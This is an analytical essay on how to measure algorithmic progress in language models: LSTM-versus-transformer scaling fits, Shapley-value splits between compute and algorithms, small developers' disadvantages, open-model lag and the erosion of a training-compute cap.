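The whole revision comes from comparing the LSTM with the transformer. It increased the transformer's estimated lead in small runs but reduced it in the extrapolation, so the two fitted slopes must have moved closer together.

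Gundlach and colleagues made at least two changes that could have done this. They trained larger LSTMs, which raised the compute of the largest run from about 3 × 10^16 to 10^17 FLOP. Since the fit starts at 10^16, the range that determines the LSTM's slope grew from half an order of magnitude to a full one. They also searched for learning rates more thoroughly. It's unclear which change mattered more, but even a small effect on the slope would have been enough, because with the line anchored at 10^16 FLOP, raising the LSTM's exponent by about 0.002 halves the gain.

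The abstract is also more cautious now. It no longer gives a total and claims only to account for "the majority of efficiency gains". That is true on a logarithmic scale, where 3,360 is 81 per cent of the way from 1 to 22,000, although it is only 15 per cent of 22,000 as a plain ratio.

In the first version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues calculated a 21,400-fold gain at 2025 budgets. Their summary in *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a post by the computing-economics lab MIT FutureTech, attributes 91 per cent of the gains at that scale to the two scale-dependent changes. The 21,400 is not directly comparable with Ho and colleagues' 22,000, though the two are close, because it refers to a budget of 2 × 10^23 FLOP, about 15 times that of the 2023 model. The comparable figure in the first version was 6,930.

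### Was it a fair comparison?

Gundlach and colleagues have two replies to the objection that better tuning might have improved the LSTM's slope. They put the same effort into tuning every architecture, and their results agree with other work, although the other work on slopes covers only transformers.

Despite the equal effort, the comparison does not treat the two architectures quite equally. The transformer's settings come from recommendations that the field had refined by 2024 and 2025, while the LSTM's come mostly from a 2017 study of a model with 10 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues point out that researchers took many years to learn how to scale transformers, and that other architectures might need similar work. This is the most serious objection, because a small improvement in the LSTM's loss would cut the total sevenfold.

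They have a better defence for using a plain 2012-era LSTM, because they cite a large comparison that found little benefit in variants of the design. If LSTMs of that kind scale badly, moving away from them counts as progress, whatever replaced them. But some of the gain they credit to the transformer might also have come from working out how to scale LSTMs properly.

Machine translation offers a rough check on the language-model fits. Hernandez and Brown found a 9-fold gain for a transformer over GNMT, Google's LSTM translation system. That transformer used about 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP, and the fits imply a lead of about 270-fold at that amount of compute. The tasks differ, and GNMT also used attention, so the 30-fold discrepancy does not refute the fits. Still, it is a reason to expect that a serious LSTM system would do much better than the extrapolated line.

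The short training passages may have held back both architectures, so they could bias the result either way.

Both architectures trained on the same collection of web text in all the runs, so a different collection would change the result only if it changed one slope relative to the other. Gundlach and colleagues accept that data may influence scaling exponents, but they did not test this. The choice of irreducible loss has a fairly small effect. They used 1.9, and the estimates they cite for similar text run from 1.68 to 2.01. Recalculating the slopes from their fitted curves gives the modern transformer a lead of about 2,700-fold if the irreducible loss is 1.7 and about 4,900-fold if it is 2.1, compared with 3,600-fold at 1.9.

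### The share is steadier than the total

The total can be ten times higher or lower, but the share that comes from scale-dependent changes hardly varies. The table shows both under several assumptions.

| Assumption | Total gain | Scale-dependent share, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 3,360 | 88% |
| Exponent gap 25 per cent narrower, anchored | 485 | 85% |
| Exponent gap 25 per cent wider, anchored | 35,860 | 91% |
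| Data (3-fold) and tokenizers (1.6-fold) added as constant gains | 16,000 | 74% |
| Narrower gap, with data and tokenizers added | 2,300 | 67% |
| Mixture-of-experts worth 7-fold and scale-dependent | 12,000 | 97% |

The last row follows an argument by Forethought that the published share is, if anything, too low, because the gain from mixture-of-experts probably grows with compute. A commenter on the MIT FutureTech post argues that dense and mixture-of-experts models with the same budget need very different amounts of text per active parameter, so a study that does not tune each separately will underestimate the difference between them.

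The share from scale-dependent changes stays high because the constant gains are small. Even if undiscovered changes with constant gains made up the whole 6.5-fold shortfall, scale-dependent changes would still account for 72 per cent of a 22,000-fold gain.

This assumes that the transformer's lead grows with compute. The experiments directly support that over only about one order of magnitude of compute, in which the lead roughly doubled, though the speech results also suggest it. If the lead had stopped growing at 10^17 FLOP, the total would be far too small to explain the headline figure, and most of the measured progress would have to come from other sources. The figure of 3,360 is therefore uncertain, but we can be reasonably confident that the lead grows with compute and that this growth accounts for a large share of the reconstructed gain.

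### Why a closer match would prove little

Multiplying 3,360 by the borrowed estimates for data and tokenizers gives about 16,000, which is within a factor of 1.4 of 22,000. The same step in the first version would have given about 33,000, which is too high. Agreement with 22,000 is weak evidence, because the anchored range runs from 485 to 35,860.

The 22,000-fold target is also unreliable, so a reconstruction that matched it exactly might be reproducing an error. The slow end of Ho and colleagues' range is only about 1.5-fold a year, which compounds to less than 100-fold even over eleven years. Whitfill's suggested correction for selection bias would cut the central estimate to about 3-fold.

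The 22,000-fold gain is also supposed to apply to models of every size, whereas the reconstruction's 3,360-fold gain applies only at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Most of the models that Ho and colleagues used were trained with far less compute. At 7 × 10^19 FLOP, about the middle of the range that contains most of them, the Retro Transformer's curve implies a total gain of about 600-fold, which widens the gap to 22,000 from 6.5-fold to about 37-fold.

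Anson Ho, in his review for Epoch AI, likewise sees no straightforward way to compare the paper's numbers with earlier estimates. He thinks the paper offers a plausible explanation for how measured progress could be several-fold a year. A 3,360-fold gain over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023 is about 2.1-fold a year, well below his own guess of 10-fold for progress that includes post-training. He also notes that models improved over the year before his review without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does.

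## How can progress be divided between compute and algorithms when they interact?

When an algorithm's gain grows with compute, there is no single correct way to divide progress between the two, because part of the improvement needs both. A common solution is the Shapley value, which averages each one's contribution over the possible orders in which they could have arrived. Using it, Ho and colleagues credited algorithms with 5 to 40 per cent of the improvement in language models, and larger models and datasets with the rest. Their equation doesn't allow for gains that grow with scale, but the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted do. On those curves, algorithms account for 13, 24 or 34 per cent of the progress from 2012 to 2023, depending on how one treats the part that needs both.

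### A gain that needs both

The division is easy when an algorithm helps equally at every level of compute. Ho and colleagues cite a study of software that solves mixed-integer linear programs, which are optimization problems where some unknowns must be whole numbers. Over about two decades, better algorithms made this software 50 times faster and better hardware made it 20 times faster, for a total of 1,000 times. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms contributed 57 per cent of the gain, whichever improvement came first.

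Now suppose that compute grows 100,000-fold and that a new architecture is worth 10 times the compute at the small budget and 1,000 times at the large one. Effective compute grows by 100,000 × 1,000, which is eight powers of ten. The architecture's share depends on the order in which one adds the two changes:

| Order | Powers of ten from the architecture | Powers of ten from compute |
|---|---|---|
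| Architecture first, then compute | 1 | 7 |
| Compute first, then architecture | 3 | 5 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2 (25%) | 6 (75%) |

The architecture alone gives one power of ten and compute alone gives five. The remaining two appear only when a developer has both. The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, is a factor's contribution averaged over every order in which the factors could be added. With two factors, A and B, it works out as

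A's share = ½·(total + A alone − B alone)

Here that is ½·(8 + 1 − 5) = 2. The formula splits the interaction equally between the two factors. This is a fairness rule, and no experiment could show that half is the right share.

The numbers in this example are close to real ones. A gain that rises from 10 to 1,000 over five orders of magnitude grows as C^0.4, and the fitted curves for the transformer and the LSTM imply growth of about C^0.39.

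The architecture's share also depends on the unit of progress. The 25 per cent is a share of powers of ten of effective compute, but Ho and colleagues divided the fall in perplexity. Suppose the old architecture's loss starts 5 above a floor of 1.9, and this gap shrinks as effective compute to the power −0.1. Perplexity starts at about 990. The new architecture alone brings it down to 355, compute alone to 33, and both together to 15. The architecture gets 65 per cent of the fall if it comes first and 2 per cent if it comes last, so its Shapley share, the average of the two, is 34 per cent. Dividing the fall in loss instead gives 22 per cent.

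### What Ho and colleagues found

Ho and colleagues worked with four factors: the number of parameters, the amount of training text, and how efficiently the algorithms of a given date use each of them. They took twelve pairs of models and used their fitted equation to divide the predicted fall in perplexity between the older and the newer model. These are the pairs with the largest and the smallest share for algorithms, in per cent:

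| Pair of models | More parameters | More text | Better use of parameters | Better use of text | Algorithms in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 12.7 | 46.5 | 4.9 | 35.9 | 40.8 |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 (2019) | 48.7 | 46.3 | 0.6 | 4.3 | 4.9 |

The published range of 5 to 40 per cent is therefore the spread across pairs of models, not a margin of error. The models in the top row are four years apart, so the equation counts four years of algorithmic progress, while GPT-2 came only a year after the transformer and was much larger. From the 2012 network to GPT-3, the equation attributes 19 per cent of the progress to algorithms.

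The share of progress attributed to algorithms fell over time. Ho and colleagues think this is most likely because spending on compute grew faster than algorithms improved. Their estimated rate of algorithmic progress did not fall after 2018, which is evidence against the other explanation they considered, that innovation slowed after the transformer.

It is safer to read the total for algorithms than the two columns behind it, which the fit could not separate reliably.

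The pair of models that spans the arrival of the transformer has a more serious problem. Between an LSTM from 2016 and a transformer from 2018, the analysis attributes 79 per cent of the improvement to more parameters and 21 per cent to algorithms. But the main equation uses only parameter count, training text and publication date, so an LSTM published in 2018 with the same number of parameters and the same text would have received the same 21 per cent. That figure is the value of two average years of progress and does not measure the transformer's contribution.

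Ho and colleagues also give a simpler split. They put the growth of physical compute since 2014 at about a million-fold and multiply it by their 22,000-fold algorithmic gain, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold. Algorithms contributed 42 per cent of that growth on a logarithmic scale. The algorithmic gain covers nine years, but compute that doubles every six months takes ten years to grow a million-fold and grows only 262,000-fold in nine. If both factors cover nine years, the share from algorithms is about 44 per cent. Epoch AI describes the contribution of algorithms as roughly half that of compute, which is lower than these figures imply (4.3 powers of ten against 6).

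Erdil and Besiroglu had used the same Shapley method on image classifiers and attributed 25 to 70 per cent of the improvement to algorithms, 30 to 55 per cent to compute and 10 to 30 per cent to data.

### Where a fixed exponent puts the interaction

An equation with one scaling exponent for all models cannot represent a gain that grows with compute. If such a gain exists, the fit will include it in the effect of either compute or the calendar year.

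Suppose that every developer has already switched to the new algorithm, which has the exponent a_new, and that nobody invents anything more. Budgets grow by a factor of e^k each year, so the logarithm of the excess loss falls by a_new·k a year. An analyst fits an equation with a single exponent a and a year effect b, which predicts a yearly fall of a·k + b. The equation matches the data whenever

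a·k + b = a_new·k

Many pairs of a and b satisfy this, and they imply very different rates of algorithmic progress, since that rate is b/a. With budgets growing 4.1-fold a year and the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues measured, the results are:

| Exponent in the fitted equation | Apparent algorithmic progress per year |
|---|---|
| 0.067 (the LSTM's) | 73% |
| 0.080 | 26% |
| 0.093 (the transformer's) | 0% |

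All three equations predict the same loss for every model on the trend. If the data contain many LSTMs and the fitted exponent is close to theirs, the transformer's steeper curve looks like algorithmic progress of 73 per cent a year. If the fitted exponent matches the transformer's, the whole improvement appears to come from compute. An exponent below 0.067 would make algorithmic progress appear even faster.

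Real datasets contain models of different sizes from the same year, which makes the exponent easier to estimate. But a single exponent still has to be some average of the LSTM's and the transformer's.

Ho and colleagues also tested equations with changing exponents, which avoid this restriction, but the doubling time then depends on the starting compute budget. Their numerical method for such cases finds how much the loss falls when compute doubles and the developer splits it optimally, and then how long algorithmic progress would take to reduce the loss by the same amount. For their preferred equation, this gives 8.6 months, close to the 8.4 from the direct formula.

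### Holding compute fixed

One can avoid averaging by asking what better algorithms would have achieved if budgets had not grown. Researchers have tested this for SAT solvers, programs that look for values that make a logical formula true. Ho and colleagues describe a 2020 study that ran 2019 solvers on 1999 hardware, and solvers from the early 2000s on 2019 hardware. The two combinations solved a similar number of problems, so by the formula above, the Shapley value would give algorithms and hardware about half the credit each, however large the interaction.

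For language models, only half of that experiment is easy to run. A modern transformer can be trained with the amount of compute used in 2012, but the other half would require training an LSTM with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the amount used for a notable 2023 model.

Forethought uses the first version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues for a calculation of this kind. The gain over the LSTM reached 21,400-fold by 2025 along the actual trend in compute, but would have been only 155-fold with compute held at 10^18 FLOP. Forethought converts these gains to doubling times of about 7 and 13 months, respectively, and concludes that algorithmic progress at constant compute was roughly half as fast as it seemed.

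The arithmetic is right if the gains accumulated over the eight years from 2017 to 2025. But the reference is an LSTM of a kind that was available in 2012, and Gundlach and colleagues themselves count from 2012 when they compare their totals with the 22,000-fold estimate. The start date changes both doubling times:

| Gain over the LSTM by 2025 | Doubling time counted from 2017 (months) | Doubling time counted from 2012 (months) |
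|---|---|---|
| 21,400-fold, along the compute trend | 6.7 | 10.8 |
| 155-fold, at a constant 10^18 FLOP | 13.2 | 21.4 |

Forethought notes that 7 months is very close to Ho and colleagues' 8 months. That agreement depends on starting in 2017, whereas the data behind the 8 months begin in 2012. The conclusion that progress was about half as fast holds whatever the start date, because the logarithm of 155 is about half that of 21,400.

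The figure of 155 also roughly holds on the revised paper's fits. An LSTM would need about 60 times as much compute to match a transformer with the older components trained with 10^18 FLOP, and the 2.6-fold gain from scale-invariant changes brings the total to just under 160-fold. This is still an extrapolation, because the matching LSTM would need about 6 × 10^19 FLOP, some 600 times as much as the largest LSTM run in the study.

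In the discussion section of the first version, Gundlach and colleagues instead put algorithmic progress at 10^18 FLOP at only 20-fold. They argued that algorithms had therefore improved less than hardware at this scale, since Moore's law would have made hardware 32 times better in ten years. The 20-fold figure is probably a mistake, because it is hard to reconcile with the same version's estimate of a 91-fold lead for the transformer at 2017 budgets, which were only about twice 10^18 FLOP. With the 155-fold figure, algorithms improved more than hardware even at a fixed 10^18 FLOP.

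Most of the 155-fold gain comes from the move from LSTMs to transformers. Without it, the gain over eight years is 2.6-fold, a doubling time of almost six years. (Neither figure includes gains from better training data.) Forethought makes the same point, and adds that the 13-month doubling time applies only at 10^18 FLOP. On the current curves, the gain at a fixed 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP is 3,360-fold.

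### Progress relative to which algorithm?

A scale-dependent gain also makes the rate of progress depend on the reference algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that differ only in how much compute they use. The compute-equivalent gain of these models over the LSTM grows by about 63 per cent a year, because each new model is larger and the transformer's lead grows with size. But their gain over dense transformers stays at 2-fold, so the rate of progress by that measure is zero.

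The published fits roughly reproduce the 63 per cent figure. If the transformer's compute budget grows 4.1-fold a year, its lead over the LSTM grows by 73 per cent a year; if the LSTM's budget grows at that rate instead, the lead grows by 48 per cent a year.

The rate depends on the reference. The table adds two calculations, one using Gundlach and colleagues' formula for the old split between parameters and text, and the other using the law Tian and colleagues fitted to mixture-of-experts models.

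| Reference algorithm | Yearly growth in the measured gain |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 63% |
| Dense transformer with the old split, around 10^20 FLOP | 26% |
| Dense transformer with the old split, around 10^22 FLOP | 59% |
| Dense transformer with a balanced split, mixture-of-experts worth a constant 2-fold | 0% |
| Dense transformer with a balanced split, mixture-of-experts gain growing as C^0.10 | 15% |

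The rate of zero therefore depends on assuming that mixture-of-experts models have the same advantage at every scale. If their advantage grew with scale, the rate would be 15 per cent, even without any new invention.

The choice of reference changes the units for measuring progress. A given fall in loss takes more LSTM compute than transformer compute, because each extra operation improves the LSTM less. In the example, effective compute grows about 6.7-fold a year in LSTM units and 4.1-fold in dense transformer units. For the same models, an analyst using LSTM units would attribute about a quarter of the yearly growth to algorithms, and one using transformer units would attribute none.

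The LSTM is a sensible reference for measuring how far the field has come since 2012, but a forecaster who wants to know how much new ideas are adding should compare each model with the best method available just before it. Gundlach and colleagues warn that the measured gain over an old algorithm can keep growing even when current methods do not improve at all. They suggest that compute, rather than time, may explain most of the historical trend. A steady rate of measured progress may even be a by-product of steadily growing compute budgets.

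### One set of curves, three shares

The reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues gives enough information to apply each method to the same period. If budgets grew 4.1-fold a year, the 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP of a notable 2023 model corresponds to about 2.4 × 10^15 FLOP in 2012, so compute grew about 5.5-million-fold, or 6.7 powers of ten. At the 2023 budget, algorithms multiply effective compute by 3,360, or 3.5 powers of ten, but at the 2012 budget the same curves and constant gains multiply it by only about 20, or 1.3 powers. Effective compute, measured in LSTM units, grew by 10.3 powers of ten in total.

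| Question | Powers of ten from algorithms | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| What would 2023 algorithms have added on a 2012 budget? | 1.3 | 13% |
| How much more compute would an LSTM need to match a 2023 model? | 3.5 | 34% |
| What do algorithms contribute on average over both orders? | 2.4 | 24% |

The interaction accounts for the gap between 13 and 34 per cent, about a fifth of all the progress. The 13 per cent figure is the one to use for judging what a fixed budget can now achieve, and the 34 per cent figure for comparing the 2023 model with its predecessors. The Shapley share is useful for reporting a single number, but it does not describe any situation a developer has faced.

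The regression by Ho and colleagues instead measures the average year-to-year improvement among models of the same size trained on the same amount of text. Its percentages are not directly comparable with those in the table, which come from a few architectures tested under controlled conditions and leave out data and tokenizers.

All of these methods also treat compute and algorithms as separate inputs, but each influenced the other. Developers had more reason to buy compute once they had an architecture that used it well, so some of the 5.5-million-fold growth in compute may be a result of the transformer. Compute also influenced algorithms. The smaller of the two original transformers took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to train in full, so a strict limit of 10^18 FLOP would have ruled out the published run that the counterfactual assumes.

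## Do developers with little compute gain less from new algorithms?

Developers with little compute probably gain less from the few algorithmic changes that help more at scale, especially the move to transformers. Most other known changes help them nearly as much as they help large developers. Small developers can also copy published recipes, buy data and learn from models that others have trained. They can therefore match earlier capabilities at a falling cost, but they are unlikely to reach the frontier without far more compute. Their disadvantage may be greatest in finding new algorithms, because an idea that helps only in large training runs can look useless in a small one.

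### The cost of a smaller budget

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with large budgets have gained more from algorithms than those with small ones. With their exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer, the gain from switching grows as C^0.39, where C is the compute spent on the transformer. A developer with 10,000 times less compute therefore gets a gain about 36 times smaller. (If the two budgets are what the developers had been spending on LSTMs, it is about 13 times smaller.)

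The table applies the published fits to two developers, whose budgets are both larger than any run in the experiment.

| | Loss at 10^18 FLOP | Loss at 10^22 FLOP | Difference | Ratio of excess losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both use LSTMs | 4.37 | 3.23 | 1.14 | 1.85 |
| Both use transformers | 3.73 | 2.68 | 1.05 | 2.36 |

Switching helps the small developer as much as having about 91 times the compute would, and the large one as much as about 3,200 times. The ratio of the small developer's excess loss to the large developer's rises from 1.85 to 2.36, so the gap widens by that measure. But the difference between their losses shrinks slightly. The difference would grow only if the small developer had less than about 5 × 10^16 FLOP.

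The transformer is also the extreme case. The next table repeats the calculation for other changes, using the estimates from earlier sections.

| Change | How many times smaller the gain is with 10,000 times less compute |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, language experiments | 36 |
| LSTM to transformer, speech experiments | 5 |
| Better split between parameters and text, 10^20 against 10^24 FLOP | 4 to 15 |
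| Mixture-of-experts, by the law of Tian and colleagues | 2.5 |
| Four newer transformer components | 1.5 |

Both developers in the example switched to transformers and corrected the split long ago, so the largest penalties are in the past. The remaining known changes penalize a small developer much less, though another change like the transformer could bring a large penalty again.

Gundlach and colleagues also write that developers at the compute frontier saw gains of tens of thousands-fold, while smaller ones saw progress closer to that of hardware. Their current curves give only about 8,000-fold at 2025 budgets. For the small developer, they use a budget of 10^16 FLOP, which one Nvidia H100 chip running at a third of its peak speed would use up in about half a minute. A group with one such chip for a month has roughly 10^21 FLOP, and at that budget the same curves give a gain of about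 1,400-fold.

### Two meanings of catching up

A small developer can catch up by reaching a fixed past capability at lower cost, or by narrowing the gap to a moving frontier. Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two effects of falling training costs in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The access effect lets more developers train a model of a given performance, and the performance effect raises the performance that developers can reach. Heim and Pilz add in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that falling costs also help large investors keep their lead, because they can use the savings to push the frontier forward.

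An algorithm with the same gain at every scale has both effects, but it doesn't change the ratio of a larger developer's effective compute to a smaller one's. Effective compute here means the compute the old algorithm would need to get the same result. If the gain grows with scale, that ratio increases.

Diminishing returns to compute can help small developers catch up. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) expects "meek" models, trained with modest resources, to approach the capabilities of the best ones because each extra unit of compute improves a model less. On the transformer curve, budgets of 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP give losses that differ by 1.05, and the difference falls to 0.68 if both budgets grow a hundredfold. The ratio of excess losses, however, stays at 2.36. Whether the small developer is catching up therefore depends on whether users care about the difference in loss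 or the share of the remaining error that a model removes.

### What 809 models show

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, and left out reasoning models. Their equation is

ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + 0.79·log10(compute) + period + developer + remainder

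where y is the score after a correction for guessing, and the left side is its log-odds. The period effect covers progress that all developers share. The developer effect covers a company's own advantages, such as better data, and the remainder covers whatever else distinguishes a model. Dividing an effect by 0.79 turns it into powers of ten of compute. Shared progress added 0.69 between the first and last of three periods, which is worth 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5 times the compute. All of it came between the first and second periods.

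Compute explains about 32 per cent of the variation across all the models, but its share is much larger at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues calculate that it accounts for 77 per cent of the performance of the best early model, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and 88 per cent for the best late one, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The compute of these top models grew about 5,000-fold, far more than the gain from shared progress.

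These shares depend on compute estimates that Mertens and colleagues acknowledge are very uncertain. The estimate for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, comes from a website and is eight times Epoch AI's speculative figure for xAI's later Grok 4. According to the equation, growth in compute should have raised the log-odds by 2.9 between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, but they rose by only 2.5, even with shared progress. GPT-4.5 therefore did much worse than its estimated compute predicts, which could mean that the estimate is too high. Returns to compute may also diminish. Among the larger models of major developers, a tenfold increase in compute adds only 0.47 to the log-odds, not 0.79.

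Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the website's estimates, which makes DeepSeek-V3 the best late model. Compute then accounts for 1.5 of the roughly 1.8 rise in log-odds. But they estimate DeepSeek-V3's compute at about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, apparently by counting all of its 671 billion parameters instead of only the active ones. Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3, is 4 × 10^24 FLOP. With that figure and the same equation, compute would contribute only about 0.55.

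Efficiency matters more away from the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed for a score of 15 per cent fell 50-fold from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Shared progress and developers' own advantages contributed about equally. Including small developers raises the reduction to about 8,000-fold. The comparison overstates Minitron's efficiency, because Nvidia made it by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and training the result to imitate the original, and the compute figure appears to cover only that training.

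All this is compatible with the argument that scale-dependent gains favour large developers, but it does not test that argument, because the main equation gives small and large models the same multiplier for shared progress. One appendix comes closer by checking whether the effect of compute itself grew over time. Its coefficient was 0.64 in the first period and 0.16 higher in the last, but with a standard error of 0.19, the estimate is too noisy to distinguish from no change. If the increase were real, the gain would grow as C^0.25, and a developer with 10,000 times less compute would get a tenth of the benefit. The sample also begins five years after the transformer appeared, so it provides little evidence about the switch from LSTMs.

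### How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

In December 2025, MIRI estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls 16- to 60-fold a year. The estimate applies only to matching a level already reached. It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and measures capability by the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of 13 scores on the index, MIRI picked out every model that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model that had done so, then fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute over time. The median decline is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average is about 60-fold.

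The individual slopes range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. The steepest starts with Grok 3, whose level Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched about a week later with roughly a tenth of the compute. Algorithms did not improve tenfold in a week, so this part of the slope reflects Grok 3's inefficiency. Dropping Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B lowers the average to 44-fold a year and leaves the median at 16-fold.

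Other objections apply to the whole method. Developers of later models could tune them to the benchmarks, and test questions may have leaked into training data. The estimate also does not count work done after training, and reasoning models do more of their work then. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, used about a tenth of the training compute of a Qwen model released 7.5 months earlier and beat it, but wrote around seven times as many tokens to complete the tests.

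Distillation also lowers the measured compute, but the MIRI author deliberately kept distilled models in because a developer who is catching up can use existing models. Including them is reasonable for measuring how quickly capabilities spread, but not for measuring how much better the algorithms are. Overall, he expects about 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

By the time a small developer can match a capability, the frontier will have moved, and how long the developer waits depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. Someone with a hundredth of the compute that the capability first required would have to wait about four years if the requirement falls 3-fold a year, 1.7 years at 16-fold and just over a year at 60-fold.

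### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek trained its V3 model while US export controls limited its access to advanced chips. Sanderson and colleagues report that the training took 2.788 million hours on H800 chips. Meta used 30.84 million hours, about 11 times as many, on the more powerful H100 to train Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well as V3 or worse. However, the two models also differ in their data and much else, and some people doubt DeepSeek's figures.

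Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argues that DeepSeek's most important innovations (a mixture-of-experts design, multi-head latent attention and mixed-precision training) work best at scale. The evidence is strongest for mixture-of-experts. Extrapolating the scaling law of Tian and colleagues to 4 × 10^24 FLOP gives a gain of about 13-fold, compared with 4.5-fold at 10^20 FLOP. So a developer with 40,000 times less compute would get about a third of the gain.

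The other two are less clear. Latent attention compresses the information the model stores about earlier tokens, which mainly saves memory when it generates text. Mixed precision speeds up operations by using fewer bits for some numbers, and it should help at any size on chips that support it. Sanderson and colleagues tested none of the three in their small models.

DeepSeek-V3 therefore shows that a developer can make up for a roughly tenfold shortage of chip time. It is much weaker evidence about developers with a thousandth of the compute, because its training run was about 300 times larger than that of the notable 2023 model used in the reconstruction. Mertens and colleagues rate DeepSeek as only 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, but they probably overcounted its compute.

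### How far open models lag

The lag between open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the best closed models shows how far followers are behind a moving frontier. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points on its capabilities index, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the lag as slightly wider than the previous estimate of around three months, from October 2025.

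The lag between open and closed models is longer for some abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at 6 to 7 months for cybersecurity in October 2026. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) expects open models to always be catching up and warns that a single number doesn't show which capabilities they have matched.

Most of the leading open models come from well-funded companies, so the lag is a poor guide to what a university group could do. Kimi K2.5, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148.2 on the index with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 about six months earlier, with perhaps 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Moonshot almost matched it with about a tenth of the compute, but OpenAI had released better models by then.

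Older capabilities now take much less compute to reach. The original GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train and scored 126. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 141 in August 2025 with less than a quarter of that compute.

### What small developers can borrow

Distillation lets a small developer benefit from a gain that appears only at scale, once someone else has trained the large model. If a mixture-of-experts teacher becomes much better when trained with 10^25 FLOP, a small student can learn from its answers with far less compute. But distillation does more to spread existing abilities than to create new ones, since a student that learns mainly from one teacher usually remains less capable than that teacher.

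A developer can also start from open weights instead of training a base model. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

Small developers can use published recipes instead of finding out for themselves what works, and such recipes account for much of the progress in the NanoGPT speedrun. But a recipe tuned for large models can harm small ones, as sparse attention did in Sanderson and colleagues' tests.

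Data is the clearest case in which small developers may benefit more than large ones. Filtering helps most when compute is scarce, and anyone can download the best public corpora. Specialist data from companies such as Scale AI costs money instead of compute, so it favours developers with large budgets.

### Ideas that pay off only at scale

Small developers can also have trouble recognizing useful new algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues point out that scale-dependent innovations may seem modest in small tests, and that some algorithms might even do harm there and help only in larger runs. For example, by the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, correcting the split between parameters and training text lowers the loss by only about 0.03 at 10^20 FLOP but by about 0.12 at 10^24 FLOP. A small lab could easily have mistaken the 0.03 improvement for noise.

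The transformer's advantage would have been easier to notice with little compute. Its fitted curve crosses the LSTM's at about 10^13 FLOP, far less than any serious experiment uses, although in speech recognition the LSTM did better at small sizes.

Josephson's example is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs. He says its benefits were not obvious in 2019 because researchers tested it mainly on small models, for which memory was not a major concern. But the original paper had already reported much faster text generation, so researchers could detect the benefit in small experiments, even though they had little use for it until models grew.

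A careful researcher can sometimes detect a gain that appears only at larger scale by testing at several smaller sizes. Suppose the old method has an exponent of 0.08, the new one has 0.10, and their curves cross at 10^18 FLOP. The new method's excess loss is 10 per cent higher at 10^16 FLOP but only 5 per cent higher at 10^17. If the lines stay straight, the new method at 10^22 FLOP will match the old one given 10 times as much compute. Errors of 2 or 3 per cent in the measured losses would hide the trend.

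Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, uses this kind of extrapolation to argue against the view that discovering new algorithms needs frontier-scale compute. He also notes that algorithmic progress has not slowed, even though fewer developers can now afford frontier-scale runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading lab may use dozens or hundreds of H100s. A hundred H100s running for a week at a third of their peak speed perform about 2 × 10^22 operations, more than the whole compute budget of the notable 2023 model.

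Researchers probably don't need a frontier-scale run to find an algorithm whose advantage grows with scale, but they do need runs large enough to distinguish that growth from noise. This favours laboratories with plenty of compute for experiments, even when all developers can use the algorithm after publication. If the laboratories keep such algorithms secret, small developers may have to wait until someone else rediscovers them.

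## What follows for compute limits and for automated AI research?

If much of the measured progress came from scaling up a few algorithms, a cap on the size of training runs should stay effective for longer than usual estimates imply. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips should also find it harder to keep speeding up AI progress. Both conclusions assume that future algorithms will resemble past ones, which nobody can yet test. A cap on training runs would not stop researchers from finding new algorithms, because they developed many of today's methods with very little compute.

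### How quickly a cap erodes

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a limit of 10^24 FLOP on any training run. As algorithms improve, a developer who stays under that limit can still train a better model each year. The proposal assumes the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, so it would also restrict research into better algorithms, a measure it calls "controversial and normally a bad idea".

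The table shows how long it would take before a run of 10^24 FLOP could match what took 10^26 FLOP when the limit began.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source of the rate | Years to make up a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | Anson Ho's best guess, including post-training | 2 |
| 3-fold | The proposed agreement | 4 |
| 1.57-fold | Patel and Han's newer data and recipes at fixed small budgets | 10 |
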